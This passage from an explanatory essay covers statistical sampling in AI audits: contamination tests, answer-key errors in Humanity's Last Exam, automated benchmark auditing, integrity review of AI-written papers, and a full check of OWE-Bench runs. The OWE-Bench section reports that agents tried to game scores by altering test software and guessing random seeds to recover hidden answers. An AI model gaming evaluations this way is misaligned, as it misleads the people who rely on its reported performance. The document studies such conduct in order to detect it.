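They then tested whether two models knew SWE-bench Verified suspiciously well. This benchmark is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality. The models saw a description of a software problem and had to name the files that needed changing, without seeing the code. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of benchmark tasks and 61% of similar tasks from the same projects. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 23 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The test used 100 pairs of tasks, and getting the margin of error below 10 points would take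 about 170 pairs.

### Errors in the answer key

Leaderboard auditors usually assume the benchmark's answer key is correct, so when the key is wrong, even a careful rerun will reproduce the wrong result.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written by academics. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, had experts check 150 of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted 44 of the answers (29%). Another 29 (19%) depended on assumptions or were open to interpretation. If the 150 questions were a random sample, the standard margin of error for the 29% would be about 7 points, or somewhat less because the sample was a large share of all such questions in the exam.

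The exam's makers responded with their own expert review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. They also announced a version that they would keep revising. The two figures cover slightly different questions and measure different things, since an expert can disagree with an answer that no published paper contradicts. Both are high enough to matter, especially when comparing models whose scores differ by a few points.

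The way the makers built the exam helps explain these rates. They kept questions that leading models had answered incorrectly, and a model will usually be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong official answers. If models are marked wrong on all 50, and on 200 of the 950 sound questions, the makers keep 250 questions and the error rate rises from 5% to 20%. Reviewers were not expected to catch every such error, because they didn't have to verify a full explanation if this would take more than about five minutes.

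OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which it selected because one of its models had not solved them consistently over many attempts. In 2026 it reported that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned.

If OpenAI's judgements are right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are flawed. The audit provides no basis for applying the 59.4% rate to the whole benchmark, which would give 297 flawed tasks. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so tasks with such tests were much more likely to be among the 138 audited.

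The other 362 tasks may not be sound either. A test can also be too lenient and accept wrong solutions, and models will tend to pass those tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI could have estimated the number of flawed tasks in the whole set by also checking a small random sample of the remaining 362. If it had found 3 flawed tasks in a sample of 50, it could have estimated about 22 among the 362, for a total of 104, or 21% of the set. A venue that audits suspicious papers more heavily needs to weight its results the same way. But OpenAI was deciding whether to keep using the benchmark, and for that it may have been enough to know that many of the models' remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark.

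### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI auditor that can check far more tasks than human experts could. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to look for conflicts among a task's instructions, software, tests and official answer. For example, a task might tell an agent to inspect a project's history with a tool called git, when git isn't installed and the history is missing.

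An audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks found at least one major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate varied from 13% for mathematics and 14% for coding to 42% for both medicine and safety. Mathematics tasks usually have a single numerical answer, while safety benchmarks often rely on AI judges or complicated marking schemes. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks and is a poor guide to the rate in any one of them.

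The estimated rate also depends on the auditor's mistakes. Wang and colleagues manually reviewed 56 of the major problems the auditor reported and fully agreed with 73%, or 91% counting partial agreement. If 73% of the flagged tasks really have major problems, the confirmed rate is about 19%. But the auditor also misses problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 problems, and the auditor fully identified 14 of them. If it catches two-thirds of problems everywhere, the true rate is 19% divided by two-thirds, or about 28%.

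The two corrections nearly cancel, but this is partly luck. With only 21 known problems, the share that the auditor catches could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 83%, and that uncertainty alone puts the true rate between about 23% and 41%. The test on Terminal-Bench 2 also used a different version of Claude and gave the auditor records of agents attempting the tasks. In the large audit, the auditor had only the tasks, so it may have missed a larger share of the problems.

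Dropping the flagged tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. The increase suggests faulty tasks had been holding scores down, but it doesn't prove the new scores are more accurate. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. If an auditor removes 100 tasks, of which the model had solved 40, the model's score rises to 310 out of 400, or 77.5%, whether the removed tasks were faulty or just difficult.

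An auditor that sees many agents fail a task may be biased toward blaming the task. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias and concluded that it didn't explain the extra problems the auditor found by using the agents' records. A manual review also fully confirmed 23 of 25 sampled major problems (92%) in SWE-bench Verified, so most of the tasks removed from that benchmark were probably faulty. Repairing those tasks and retesting the models would give a better estimate of the effect than removing them.

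### Sampling AI-written research

Reports by AI research agents contain many claims to audit. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three reports by their research agent. The experts judged 81 (79%) accurate.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85% |
| Findings from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82% |
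| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 58% |

The overall figure obscures the weakest part of the reports, the interpretations. Only about three in five of these were accurate, though readers may care about them most. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 19 statements (Wilson interval 36% to 77%).

Drawing all the statements from three reports adds uncertainty, as does checking several claims from one paper. If the 102 statements were independent, the margin of error for the 79% would be about 8 points. If the correlation between statements in the same report were only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 24 independent statements, and the margin would be 16 points. Checking a few statements from each of 30 reports would have made better use of the same effort.

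A larger experiment covered whole papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on AI without human help, for about $1,120 each. Of the 88 volunteer reviewers recruited, 55 submitted reviews, covering 140 of the papers. They had each paper's code, logs and raw results, and looked for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented citations, fabricated results and methods that didn't match the code. They flagged problems in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%).

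The other 26 papers received no review. The share of papers with problems in the whole collection could therefore be anywhere from 23%, if all 26 were sound, to 39%, if none were. Reviewers chose papers that matched their interests, so nobody knows whether the unreviewed papers resembled the rest.

The number of reviewers per paper matters more. Of the 282 reviews, 47 flagged a problem, and these covered 39 papers. At least 31 of those papers had only one flag, although two-thirds of the reviewed papers had two or three reviews. If reviewers usually noticed the same problems, their flags would have overlapped more.

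A simple model can reproduce Tang and colleagues' numbers. It assumes that some papers have an integrity problem, that each reviewer has the same independent chance of flagging it, and that reviewers never flag a sound paper. The model matches the numbers if each reviewer catches only about 27% of problems and about 61% of the papers have one. One reviewer per paper would then flag 17% of papers on average, and three would together flag 38%.

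The true rate could well be lower than 61%, because some flags may have been mistakes. Reviewers may also have seen the same fault and disagreed about whether it was serious enough to flag. An AI analysis of their comments found that 44% of reviews described some integrity failure, though only 17% formally flagged one. Reviewers flagged the problem in 20 of the 22 reviews that mentioned a nonexistent method, but in only 22 of the 64 that mentioned faulty experimental design. The 27.9% figure applies only to these papers and this number of reviewers, and a more thorough audit would probably have flagged more.

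Tang and colleagues also found that three of the 284 reviews they received didn't match their assigned papers. One duplicated a review of another paper, and one discussed a paper that the system hadn't written. The researchers excluded those two and moved the third to the correct paper.

Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 43.5% of reviews that gave the lowest rating and in 2% of those that gave the highest rating anyone awarded. Low ratings may be a useful warning sign for future audits, but the same person gave both the rating and the flag, and someone who has just found fabricated results will rate the paper badly. Tang and colleagues would need ratings from reviewers who hadn't seen the code and logs to test this properly.

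### Checking every run in OWE-Bench

Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 OWE-Bench runs for cheating, rather than a sample. The 14 models had attempted each of the 26 tasks eight times. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each finding by hand before counting it.

Cole and colleagues counted 38 attempts to get a score without doing the intended work (1.3% of runs). Some agents tried to alter the test software, and one tried to recover the hidden answers by guessing the random seeds that had generated them. Only eight attempts earned any reward. Setting those scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings.

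A random sample of 50 runs would have had about an even chance of missing all 38 cheating attempts, and a 13% chance of including at least one of the eight that earned a reward. Auditing 5% of the runs would have raised the chance of including a rewarded attempt to 34%. A sample could have shown that cheating was uncommon, but finding and removing all the affected scores required checking every run.

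The ranking stayed the same mainly because cheating rarely worked. Final scoring ran on a separate system that agents couldn't reach, with its own clean copy of the test software. Without that protection, a few successful attempts could have changed the ranking. Each model's average covers 208 runs, so a single fake perfect score could add almost half a point, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were only 0.4 points apart.

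The count also excludes any attempts that the AI reviewers missed. Checking their findings by hand removes false alarms but doesn't reveal missed attempts. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that finding no attempts by a model doesn't prove that there were none. If the reviewers caught half of all attempts, the true total would be 76 instead of 38.

People could estimate how many attempts were missed by reading a random sample of the 2,874 runs without a counted attempt. If they read 300 and found no cheating, the upper limit on the rate of missed attempts would be about 1%, or about 29 runs. If they found two attempts, the best estimate would be about 19 missed attempts, for a total of 57 including those already counted. Even an automated check of every run therefore needs a random human audit, which has to be quite large when cheating is rare.

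Planted examples would take less work. While building the benchmark, Cole and colleagues told agents to maximise their scores without doing the intended work. They could mix such runs with ordinary ones to test the AI reviewers, though planted cheating, like other planted errors, may be easier to spot than unprompted cheating.

### When automated review can replace sampling

Automated review can make sampling unnecessary when a check takes few resources and gives a conclusive result. For example, a program can compare every submitted file with its fingerprint, or recalculate every average on a leaderboard, with almost no errors, so auditors don't need to estimate the error rate from a sample.

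Most AI reviewers are less reliable than that, and their reliability depends heavily on what they can see. OWE-Bench's reviewers read the commands that agents had run, which are often enough to tell whether an agent cheated. A reviewer that reads only the finished paper produces another proxy score, however many papers it reads. Tang and colleagues ran one such reviewer on the FARS papers, and it rated them 5.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.2 from the people who had the code and logs.

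Yang and colleagues show why even a simple automated check needs testing before use. They asked models to name files and also to reproduce the code that had fixed each problem, then used a program to detect lines copied from the original fix. When they compared the program's results with human judgements, both matches it had reported for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false. They also couldn't establish that the program caught enough real copying, so they drew no conclusions from its results.

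When an automated reviewer checks the claims, people audit a sample of its verdicts rather than the claims directly. The sample includes claims that the reviewer passed. People can then use the results to correct the estimated overall error rate, as with any AI judge.

A larger automated audit leaves more individual mistakes to correct. Wang and colleagues' auditor flagged 8,819 tasks as having major problems. If 27% of those flags are at least partly wrong, about 2,400 tasks need rechecking, and checking 56 problems by hand doesn't show which ones. A benchmark's owner can use the flags to decide what to inspect first, but should confirm a flaw before removing a task.

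### Outside auditors and sampling rules

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. No widely used standard for AI audits appears to set the share of claims an auditor should check.

Existing guidance on AI audits mostly doesn't address how many of a company's claims to test or how to choose them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* call for independent audits at least once a year, planned according to risk. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting AI audits, which covers the auditors' conflicts of interest, their access to the system, and the time and computing power they had. An auditor could audit every year and report on access but check only a few results that the company suggested. Readers couldn't tell this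 from the schedule or the report on access.
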